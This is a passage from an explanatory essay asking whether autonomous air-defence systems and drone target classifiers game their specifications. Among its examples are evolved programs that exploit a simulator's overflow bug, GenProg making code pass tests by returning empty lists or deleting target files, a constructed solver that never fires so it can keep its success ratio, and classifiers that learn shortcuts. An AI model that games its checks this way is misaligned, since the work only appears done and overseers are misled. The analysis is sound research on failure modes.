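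Two incidents in 2026 are even weaker evidence about fixed rules, because neither is known to involve a ground-based system applying one. In March, Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. Later reports, summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, suggested that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired all three missiles. In December, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that the military attributed this to "incorrect targeting".

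Blaming operators can hide decisions made long before. Ding argues that the Pentagon buys software in a way that involves operators only at the end of development, when changing the design is expensive. Hawley says that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. Both points apply to the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew's approval added almost no independent check.

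### Why these accidents were not gaming

On the public evidence, the Patriot rule fails the first two parts of the three-part test, which require a score and a process that selects behaviour by that score. The rule compared a radar track with a set of criteria and assigned the track a category. Patriot received no score for destroying the Tornado, and no process had tried different ways of classifying aircraft and kept the one that led to the most launches.

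The rule was still misspecified. It used "flies like an anti-radiation missile and doesn't answer" as a proxy for "is an anti-radiation missile", and a descending aircraft with a broken transponder satisfied the proxy. A lethal failure of this kind needs no optimiser, so rule-based weapons are not safe just because they do not game their specifications.

The distinction helps predict what will go wrong next, but it should not affect how seriously anyone takes these fatal accidents or who is held responsible for them.

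A fixed rule makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, in every copy of the software. Another Tornado with a failed transponder, descending on the same path, would have met the same criteria for classification as a missile. But this repetition also makes the fault easier to fix. The commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Either could work, because the software's classification rules would not change in response.

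The F/A-18 case shows the limits of that reassurance. The commanders' change after the first accident may have helped cause the second, even though the software did not adapt. The people and circumstances around a fixed rule keep changing, and a change can expose a gap nobody had noticed.

### Four ways a proxy breaks

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways this happens. Their paper is about proxies under pressure from optimisation. A fixed rule applies little such pressure itself, but the four mechanisms still help to explain its failures, and the fourth involves an outside optimiser.

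**Regressional.** A proxy is the thing we care about plus some error, so selecting cases with high readings also selects cases with large errors. Patriot's rule selects in this sense when it picks out the few tracks that look most like missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign, and nine engagements of real ballistic missiles. Suppose that a rule detects every missile and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of friendly flights as missiles. The share of its missile labels that are correct is then

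9 / (9 + 41,000*f*).

Even if *f* is only one in 10,000, the rule produces about four false labels alongside the nine true ones, so only 69 percent of its labels are right. Against 900 missiles, more than 99 percent would be right. That is why the board said that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed in heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq. Patriot actually made two fatal mistakes in 41,000 flights, but they were 18 percent of its 11 engagements.

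In an **extremal** failure, a proxy that works well under ordinary conditions breaks down in unusual ones. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth as a binary number with the last digits cut off, losing about 0.000000095 seconds per count. This hardly mattered over a few hours, but after 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky. Ding reports that specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

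Patriot's automatic mode has a similar history. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among far more aircraft, so an object that looks like a missile is much more likely to be something else.

**Causal** failures occur when two things tend to go together but forcing the first does not produce the second. A crew that holds fire is often checking the target, so a pause is a reasonable sign of human judgement. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders imposed a pause by putting the launchers on standby. On Hawley's account, this did not produce a check, because the director's order ended the pause and the system fired.

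A failure is adversarial when other people who know or can guess the proxy deliberately satisfy it, or avoid satisfying it, for their own purposes. In war, the enemy has every reason to do this.

### When the enemy does the optimising

The Styx, a Soviet anti-ship missile, for example, used a strong radar echo as its proxy for a ship. Its crew fired it towards a ship, and near the ship's expected position the missile switched on a radar seeker and steered towards a strong echo. In October 1967 Egyptian boats used Styx missiles to sink the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, killing 47 people.

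Israel spent the following years developing jammers and chaff to mislead the seeker, as Abraham Rabinovich recounts in *The Boats of Cherbourg* (1988). In October 1973 Israeli missile boats met Syrian boats armed with the Styx off the port of Latakia. The Syrian missiles had about twice the range of the Israeli ones, but they all missed, and so did those that Egyptian boats fired a day or two later. The proxy that had worked against a ship with no such defences failed against an opponent who had studied it.

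By the three-part test, the Styx was not gaming anything, because it had no score for its behaviour and did not change its rule. But Israel's engineers and crews met all three parts. They wanted missiles to miss, they compared ways to cause that and kept those that seemed to work, and a cloud of chaff satisfied the seeker's rule while defeating its purpose. Similarly, a student who copies homework exploits a marking scheme that optimises nothing itself.

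A fixed rule doesn't search for new failures, but an enemy can, with as many tries as time and money allow. As with an optimiser, more tries make finding a loophole more likely. A successful decoy design would then probably work against every missile with the same seeker until engineers changed the seeker. Keeping the criteria secret helps the defender, because the enemy then has to guess them, capture a weapon or watch how it behaves.

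Safeguards that protect friendly aircraft from a fixed rule can also create openings for an enemy. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which would have helped aircraft like the Tornado. But if Patriot held its fire against anything in a corridor, an enemy who discovered the route could send missiles along it. An enemy who learned the code for the unencrypted IFF signal could likewise imitate a friendly aircraft. Encryption makes imitation much harder but doesn't protect a friendly pilot whose transponder has lost power.

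An enemy can choose only what the weapon detects, and the rule limits what the weapon does in response. A false radar transmitter might draw a Harpy to a worthless target or one beside a hospital, but it could not make the Harpy attack something that emits no signal. Testers of a fixed-rule weapon can therefore concentrate on the inputs an enemy could produce, including combinations that no friendly pilot or engineer would think to try.

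## Optimisation inside and behind weapons described as rule-based

In the second step of their argument, sceptics claim that deployed autonomous weapons contain neither a score nor a process that uses one to select behaviour. Air defence is difficult to reconcile with that claim. When more threats arrive than a battery can shoot at, its crew or software must select which to engage and with what. Researchers have treated that choice as an optimisation problem since the 1950s, long before anyone applied machine learning to it. Optimisation can also happen before a weapon enters service, while engineers or a search program set the rules it will follow.

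### Assigning interceptors to threats

The operations researchers Merrill Flood and Alan Manne set out the weapon-target assignment problem in 1957, according to *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*. In its usual form, software gives each threat *i* a value *V*<sub>*i*</sub>, which stands for the harm it would do if it got through. One shot destroys the threat with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of shots assigned to it. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the threat survives them all with probability (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*x*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>. The solver then chooses the assignments that minimise the expected surviving value,

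Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*x*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>,

without using more interceptors than the battery has.

Each further shot at the same threat removes less expected harm. With *V* = 10 and *p* = 0.7, the first shot removes 7 points and the second only 2.1. If all the interceptors are alike, a solver can therefore find the best allocation by assigning each one in turn to the threat where it removes the most expected harm.

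Real batteries may have several kinds of interceptor, in which case this shortcut can miss the best answer. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If each of 15 different weapons can be assigned to any of 20 threats or left unused, there are 21<sup>15</sup> possible assignments, or about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Designers usually use approximate methods instead. *Real-time Allocation of Firing Units To Hostile Targets* tested several and found that many gave high-quality solutions to small problems.

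### What Patriot's manual describes

There is little public evidence about which systems use such solvers. The most detailed document, the U.S. Army's 1987 field manual *Operations and Training Patriot*, covers Patriot's original design and describes a priority list.

Commanders list the places that Patriot should defend and give each a priority from 1, the most important, to 8. The software works out which of these places an aircraft threatens and gives the aircraft the priority of the most important one. It also calculates how long the crew can wait before firing. If the aircraft could reach the defended place in 90 seconds and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach the aircraft, the crew can wait 50 seconds.

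Eligible targets then go into a "to-be-engaged queue". The software sorts them by priority and, within each priority, by how soon an interceptor can reach them, soonest first. Targets with less than ten seconds left move to the front, and those it is too late to stop go to the back. The software re-evaluates the queue every second. In automatic mode, Patriot engages targets in this order, moving to the next if it cannot engage the top one immediately.

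The queue cannot have been minimising the sum above using these priorities, because the sum requires values for which twice the number means twice the harm. According to the U.S. Army manual, Patriot's priorities give only a ranking, so a place with priority 2 is not three times as important as one with priority 6, and changing the 6 to a 3 would make no difference.

Like Phalanx's ranking of threats, the queue is a basic form of selection, so the sceptics' second step is too strong as worded. But the queue determines only the next shot and does not compare whole plans, so it could never produce a plan that improves a total by leaving some threats alone. Its failures come from how it ranks threats. For example, according to the manual, the battery does not defend itself as an asset unless somebody has put it on the list.

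Patriot also judges whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile by adding points for friendly signs and subtracting points for hostile ones. It uses the total to classify the aircraft, not to rank its own possible actions, so the total is not a score in the sense of the three-part test.

Patriot may not be typical. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, write that operational systems often still rely on simple rules, such as engaging the closest threat first, partly because they must decide so quickly. Chakour (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*, a report for a US Defense Department information centre, likewise describes conventional weapons as mostly following "a preprogrammed set of rules". Both statements support the sceptics, but neither names a system, and both works argue for newer methods, which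 look better when older systems are described as simple.

The patent *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment* describes another design of this kind. The software computes a threat index. If the index reaches a threshold, the software recommends weapons in order of how soon each could intercept the threat. A patent does not show that anyone deployed the design.

Solvers that search more widely appear mainly in research. The Naval Research Laboratory's *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms* describes programs that AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. These programs ran in a test system. The software in today's air defences is mostly secret, and some of it may well contain such a solver, so it matters what one would do with a bad objective.

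### A solver with the wrong values

In a hypothetical example, three objects are approaching a town, and the battery defending it has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. The software assigns a value of 10 to a missile, 10 to a decoy that it fails to recognise, and 4 to a drone. It values drones by type, so the score does not reflect that this one is heading for a hospital. The true values are 10 for the missile, 0 for the decoy and 10 for the drone.

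| Targets of the two interceptors | Expected loss, by the solver's values | Expected loss, by the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Missile and decoy | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Missile and drone | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| Decoy and drone | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Missile twice | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Decoy twice | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Drone twice | 20.4 | 10.9 |

The solver selects the missile and the decoy because engaging them gives the lowest calculated expected loss, 10. The true expected loss is 13, and engaging the missile and the drone would have reduced it to 6.

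Correcting the decoy's value would fix the choice even if the drone's value stayed at 4. Correcting only the drone's value would leave all three objects at 10, so nothing in the values would make the solver choose the drone over the decoy.

This proxy meets the formal definition of hackable, because the assignment that scores better does worse by the true values. Still, it would be odd to say that the solver gamed it, because the search contributes nothing to the failure. Firing at the top objects on a list sorted by value would hit the same two, and a careful officer who believed the same numbers would choose them too. The solver correctly carried out a misspecified objective, and better values would fix the problem.

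Good values for the factors in a cost function are hard to find. *Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance* (Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz, 2025), from the German aerospace centre DLR, proposes a cost function for redirecting interceptors already in flight. *Towards Cooperative Guidance in Air Defense* (2026), also from DLR, says it is "not yet clear" how to use expert knowledge to set and balance the cost factors.

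One of those factors is a switching cost *s*, which engineers tune by hand. The solver adds *s* to the cost of any new pairing of interceptor and threat, so that interceptors do not swap targets repeatedly. Suppose an interceptor is flying towards a decoy, and new radar data raise the cost of staying on it to 5, while switching to a real missile would cost 3 before *s* is added. With *s* = 1, switching costs 4 in total, so the interceptor switches. With *s* = 2.5, switching costs 5.5, so it continues towards the decoy.

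Accounting for the cost of ammunition raises a similar problem. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, so somebody must decide how much protection a given saving is worth. In the constructed example, a shot at the drone removes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points of expected harm by the solver's values. If engineers treated the cost of an interceptor as equivalent to 3 points of harm, the solver would let the drone through to the hospital even with interceptors to spare.

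Simplifying the sum can also remove the fact that a second shot at the same threat achieves less. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) says that practical systems score each pairing of interceptor and threat separately, using the current motion of both and weights for the mission. These scores leave out the reduced value of a second shot because they take no account of where the other interceptors are going. If the only constraint is that every interceptor gets one target, each gets the target that scores best for it, and they may all get the same one. A further constraint, such as at least one shot at every threat, would prevent this.

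### A solver with the wrong score

In a second constructed example, the solver has accurate information but a bad objective. A battery has three interceptors and faces three threats: a slow drone, which a shot destroys with probability 0.95, and two missiles, each of which a shot destroys with probability 0.6. The engineers want the battery to be reliable, so they have the solver maximise the expected share of engaged targets that the battery destroys.

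Engaging all three threats scores (0.95 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.72. Engaging the drone and one missile scores about 0.78, and engaging the drone alone scores 0.95. The solver therefore fires one interceptor at the drone and none at the missiles, leaving two interceptors unused. This destroys 0.95 threats on average, whereas engaging all three would destroy 2.15.

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so a solver with this objective would engage only the easiest target in an attack of any size. If the battery engages nothing, the share is zero divided by zero, and a programmer has to choose a value for it. If the programmer chose 1, on the grounds that no shot had missed, the solver would never fire.

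This is specification gaming, even though nothing in the battery has learned anything. The solver chooses actions by their score, and holding fire raises that score while defeating the battery's purpose. The search causes the problem, because a plain list would have sent an interceptor at each threat. The problem would also disappear if engineers counted every ignored threat as a failure, because engaging the drone alone would then score 0.32 and engaging all three threats would still score 0.72.

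Armed forces and researchers use ratios of this kind to describe results. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), a US Army report, describes 82 percent of Patriot's engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq as successful. Such a ratio is harmless as a description and would become dangerous only as a target for a system that could choose its engagements.

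The alternative to closest-threat-first that Starý and colleagues propose has a subtler weakness. It scores each pairing of a weapon *i* with a threat *j* as

*U*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*T*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*C*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where *P* is the chance of interception, *T* reflects the time remaining, *C* is cost efficiency, and the weights in the "balanced" setting are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No term measures the damage that the threat would do. Each type of threat does have a coefficient for how dangerous it is, such as 0.2 for a small drone and 0.75 for a cruise missile. But the coefficient enters the formula for *P* as a reduction, because dangerous threats are harder to hit. Other things being equal, a more dangerous threat is therefore a less attractive target.

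In simulated attacks by 20 threats, this method raised the expected number of kills from 5.91 to 6.54, with a small drone and a ballistic missile each counting as one kill. The average time to spare per engagement also rose, from 208 to 478 seconds, which could mean that the method moved interceptors from fast missiles to slow drones. If so, the town below might suffer more damage even though the battery destroyed more threats. This is only a possibility, and the simulation used generic figures for an unbuilt system. Weighting each kill by the damage it prevents would be an easy way to check.

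### Gaming frozen into fixed code

A weapon with no solver on board can still follow rules that a solver produced. In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the gear that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes. In digital evolution, a computer generates many variants of a program, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats the process.

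The landing aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the controller slows the aircraft by varying the pressure on the drums. Feldt's score rewarded programs that stopped a simulated aircraft with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected evolution to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, and they worked even for heavy bombers.

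Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large to fit can roll over to zero, like a car's odometer after 999,999. The evolved programs braked so hard that the calculated force rolled over. The simulator therefore recorded no force and no stress, and gave the programs a perfect score. On a real ship, the same programs would have applied an enormous force to the aircraft and its pilot.

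The programs passed all three parts of the test while they were evolving. But if someone had installed one on a ship, an inspector who looked only at the finished program would have found a fixed, deterministic controller with no score or search, even though selection for a faulty score had produced its behaviour.

None of these programs was used outside Feldt's simulation, and an arresting gear is not a weapon. The collection also can't be used to estimate how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They do say that the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In their sequel, Dharna and colleagues argue that the problem extends well beyond evolutionary methods.

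### Rules tuned to pass a test

Most weapon rules come from engineers, not digital evolution, but engineers also try settings, run tests and keep what scores well. Could a threshold tuned to an acceptance test, the trial a weapon must pass before a customer takes it, go wrong in the same way?

Software repair offers a close parallel. GenProg evolves fixes for faulty code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. Like the solver that never fires, the program met the test without doing its task. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched target files, and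 one version deleted the files, which gave it and other versions perfect scores. In both cases the result was ordinary code that had passed its tests.

Human engineers would notice if a program returned nothing, but they are more likely to be misled by luck. Suppose an air defence gun succeeds in 70 percent of engagements regardless of how one of its thresholds is set, and each test consists of ten engagements. The chance of a perfect result is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent. If engineers try 50 settings and test each separately, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is about 76 percent. They would then install that setting even though it is no better than the others.

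A threshold can also fit a feature of the trials that need not hold in war. If every target drone in the trials flies below 300 metres a second, lowering the gun's upper limit on target speed to 300 will remove some false alarms and miss none of the targets. The gun will score better but ignore any missile that flies faster. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how the engineers chose the limit. If they tried many limits and kept the one with the best score, all three parts of the test for gaming apply, with the engineers as the optimiser. If they assumed that no missile flies faster, it is only misspecification.

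Detailed test records are often secret, so it is hard to establish whether this has happened in a fielded weapon. An American missile defence experiment comes close to being an example. In June 1997 the Pentagon tested an infrared sensor in space on a mock warhead and a set of decoys. The contractor TRW had written software to tell the warhead from the decoys by comparing each object's features with the expected features that engineers had entered. After the flight, TRW and its partner Boeing ran the software on the data and reported that it had succeeded.

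GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review by the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes how that success was achieved. The contractors had used only about a third of the signals the sensor collected, and TRW had reduced the software's reference data to match the signals being analysed. They disclosed both facts in writing in April 1998. A team of outside scientists found the software well designed, despite some weaknesses, and predicted that it would work in a future test if the objects behaved as expected. The team warned that defenders may not know beforehand how the objects in a real attack will behave.

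This evidence is weaker than it first seems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud, and the Pentagon called the findings irrelevant because it had since chosen a different design. Officials told GAO that the flight was an early experiment, not a test of whether the sensor met its requirements. Selecting data can make a system look better than it is, but it is gaming only if somebody tried several selections and kept the best, which GAO's findings do not establish. The findings do show how much a reported success can depend on the test matching the assumptions built into the software.

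The next tests were early intercept attempts. An independent panel advised that hitting a warhead was difficult enough without decoys, and the programme manager limited these tests to one decoy, a large balloon. That was sensible for learning to hit a warhead, but software that engineers tuned to those tests would only have to tell a warhead from a balloon.

### How far a short list of actions helps

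Sceptics can accept that solvers and tuned rules optimise something but still argue that a short list of permitted actions leaves little to exploit. A solver for air defence can only pair interceptors with threats or hold them back. Engineers can read its objective and, in a small case, check every option. The first constructed example has only ten possible assignments, including those that leave an interceptor unused.

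Patriot's manual describes limits that a bad ranking cannot override. Targets that the system has identified as friends never enter the queue. Unidentified targets enter it only where commanders have declared "weapons free", their least restrictive setting, and in a "weapons hold" area the system engages nothing automatically. These limits depend on correct identification, though, which failed when a Patriot shot down the Tornado and killed its crew.

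The reply works well against elaborate exploits and less well against simple ones. Every air defence system can hold fire, and the second constructed solver needed no other action. Feldt's programs controlled only the pressure on two drums, but they could set it high enough to break the simulator's arithmetic. A cap on the pressure would have prevented this, so the range of each action matters as well as the number of actions.

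Engineers cannot check every option in larger problems, but they can still forbid whole classes of options. They might require that no interceptor stay idle while it could reach an unengaged hostile missile. That rule would stop the second solver from ignoring missiles in an attack of any size. But it would also make the battery fire at every decoy it mistook for a missile, so an enemy could empty the launchers with cheap decoys.

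A human supervisor may not catch a failure to fire. The power to break off an engagement does not help when a solver leaves two missiles unengaged, because there is no launch to stop. According to the 1987 manual, operators can engage targets by hand while the system is in automatic mode, but they would have to notice in time that the software was not engaging the missiles.

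## Weapons that recognise targets with trained image classifiers

The rules in Patriot and Harpy use a few measured quantities, such as an object's speed or the features of a radar signal. A camera image has millions of pixels, and engineers have had little success writing rules that pick out a tank from them. Developers therefore train a classifier to recognise the target and use ordinary code to determine whether to strike, which makes the weapon partly learned and partly rule-based.

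### From labelled images to a decision to strike

For each labelled training image, the classifier's neural network calculates a number *z*<sub>*k*</sub> for every category *k*, then turns these numbers into probabilities:

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>*k*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>.

Training adjusts the network's internal settings θ to minimise a quantity called the loss. A common choice is

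*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of *N* images and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its correct label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the image adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gives the correct label only 0.1, the image adds 2.3.

Engineers then write a rule for using the trained network's output, such as "attack if the probability of a tank exceeds 0.8 in five successive frames inside the permitted area". This rule is as fixed as any in Phalanx, and it uses that output as a proxy for the presence of a tank.

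The proxy can fail badly on unfamiliar objects. Suppose the only categories are tank, truck and car, and the camera is pointed at a farm shed. If the network's three numbers for the shed are 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives an 84 percent probability that it is a tank, because the probabilities of the three categories have to add up to one. Developers can add a category for "none of these", but they have to supply examples of it, and no set of examples covers everything a drone might fly over.

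The loss also penalises classifying a van as a tank no more than classifying a tank as a van, unless developers weight the two mistakes differently. In a weapon, the first mistake could kill a family, while the second might only waste a drone.

### Shortcut learning

A network can also score well for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions.

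They demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its performance fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than shape.

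A classifier could have solved the original task in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Developers usually test on a random part of their data that they set aside, and all three rules pass such a test. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training data can show which rule the classifier learned.

The same thing happens with real photographs. Networks that recognised cows on grass have failed to recognise them at the beach, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

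For a weapon, detecting a tank on an empty hillside is a more worrying error than missing one on a beach. If the detector misses a tank, the weapon fails to attack, but a false detection might lead it to attack whatever is there.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reports that networks tend to learn easy features, such as background or texture, when these are enough to classify the training images correctly. More data does not necessarily help, because cows usually stand on grass in new images too. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts, and *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) still called the problem ubiquitous among the failures of neural networks.

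### Does a shortcut count as gaming?

A classifier's use of a shortcut is arguably gaming, because training selects the classifier's settings by a score, the loss, and a shortcut can improve that score while defeating the classifier's purpose.

Suppose a rule based on a tank's shape labels 95 percent of the training images correctly, missing some tanks that are half hidden. A rule based on track marks in the sand gets 98 percent, so training favours it. In farmland, where tractors also leave tracks, the shape rule might get 90 percent and the track rule 55. The track rule does better on the proxy, which is accuracy on the training images, but worse on what the developers wanted. The proxy therefore meets the formal definition of hackable.

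Geirhos and colleagues compare taking shortcuts to a student learning a history chapter by rote and doing well in a multiple-choice exam. Krakovna and colleagues give the similar example of a student who copies homework.

The argument that specification gaming doesn't threaten these weapons is that a classifier can't change its situation to earn more reward. OpenAI's boat-racing agent did so by circling, and each lap brought more points. A classifier's labels have no effect on its training images, so it can't make the next image easier. Once deployed, it doesn't calculate a loss, so a drone that mistakes a shed for a tank gains nothing from the error and has no process that looks for more sheds.

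A better objection is that a shortcut often works during training. Anyone watching the boat could see that it was not racing, but a network that relies on grass labels the cows in its training pictures correctly and fails only when the setting changes. If the shape rule and the shortcut score equally well, the loss does not favour either, and the network learns whichever is easier. The formal definition then does not apply, because it requires the bad rule to score higher.

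Both sides are partly right. When a shortcut scores higher than the intended rule, training has gamed its objective and the shortcut stays in the finished product, much as happened when digital evolution produced Feldt's programs for stopping aircraft. When the shortcut and the intended rule score equally, or the detector meets something unlike anything in its training data, "misspecification" is the better word. The drone itself does not game anything in flight in any of these cases.

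This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because a learned shortcut is harder to repair than a faulty written rule. An engineer can read Phalanx's speed limits but can't find a line in a network's code that refers to grass. Engineers usually have to add images that break the connection, such as tanks without track marks and track marks without tanks, and retrain the network. The retrained network may then rely on a different shortcut, such as a style of camouflage paint.

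### Project Maven outside the desert

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video, provides the best public figures on how military detectors perform in a new setting. Its software now combines many kinds of data and includes language models. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how computer vision helps soldiers identify targets and the chain of command approves a strike, so the software does not fire by itself.

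Reports of Project Maven's early accuracy seem to conflict. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in early use in Somalia were wrong.

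Both figures can be true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patches of ground contain a vehicle, and a detector labels 80 percent of each kind of patch correctly. It finds 40 of the vehicles and raises 190 false alarms among the 950 empty patches. Its accuracy is 80 percent, but 83 percent of its detections are wrong. Under a rule to fire on every detection, 83 percent of the shots would be aimed at empty patches.

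Much of the video used to train Maven came from the Middle East, where American drones were already flying. Manson told The Wire China that when the military used the algorithms in the Philippines, with different objects and a mostly green background, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, and they were useless for assessing damage because they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off.

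The Maven team then collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Scores slowly began to recover. Kraus writes that by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, and that it sent 267 on its busiest day.

Maven still had trouble identifying tanks in snow. According to Bloomberg figures that York (2024) cites in *NYT*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell to 30 percent in snow.

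Either shortcut learning or unfamiliarity could explain these drops. The algorithm may have relied on sandy backgrounds to detect tanks, or it may have failed to recognise snow-covered tanks because it had never seen one. Telling these apart would require testing the algorithm on images of desert tanks pasted onto snow and of sand with no tank. Manson's account mentions no such test, so Maven is good evidence that detectors fail in new places but weak evidence of specification gaming.

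These percentages date from 2024 or earlier, and public accounts of the years since are mostly descriptive. Manson reports that the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships in 2023, and has since shown the top US general an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking, but this is a sensor problem that would also affect a detector that had learned no shortcuts.

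Сизов (2026) reports in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, citing DefenseScoop, that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from the war in Ukraine to its library of training material. The footage should reduce the problem with snow, but it does not show how a detector trained on it would perform in Taiwan.

Human review has limited the damage from Maven's mistakes, but it may be becoming less thorough. One officer quoted by Kraus described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson also describes efforts to put Maven's ship-recognition algorithms on cheap attack drones in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Those efforts did not go well, partly because the drone makers preferred their own software. If they succeed, a detection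 could lead directly to an attack.

### Last-stretch autonomy in Ukraine

Most machine vision on Ukrainian and Russian attack drones only tracks a target that the operator has chosen. The operator flies the drone by video, selects a target on the screen and locks the software onto it. The onboard computer then finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was the only way either side had used machine vision at scale.

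Jamming is the main reason for the technique. If a jammer cuts off a radio-controlled drone's video and commands just before impact, the drone is useless unless it has locked on to its target and can finish the attack alone. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reports that both armies field drones that sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack this way. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect.

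Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone of this kind is semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the individual target. The software can track the target without identifying it, by finding the part of each new frame that best matches the part the operator selected. It may then drift from one truck to a similar truck beside it, but this is a tracking error and the drone gains nothing from it.

With lock-on, an operator has already looked at the object and decided to attack it. When the weapon selects its own target, there are many more chances for error. Suppose a detector mistakes 1 percent of harmless objects for targets, and its mistakes are independent. If a drone is set to attack the first object that passes its threshold, and its route takes it past 200 harmless objects before any real target, the chance that it mistakes at least one of them for a target is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>,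 or about 87 percent.

This calculation resembles the earlier one about an optimiser that tries many behaviours, but here the drone only encounters more objects. It would come closer to gaming if it surveyed an area and attacked whatever received the highest probability. An enemy could then build a decoy that received a higher probability than a real tank. Even so, the drone would be carrying out a misspecified objective, like the air defence solver that used an interceptor on a decoy because of a wrong value.

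### The ten drones near Bakhmut

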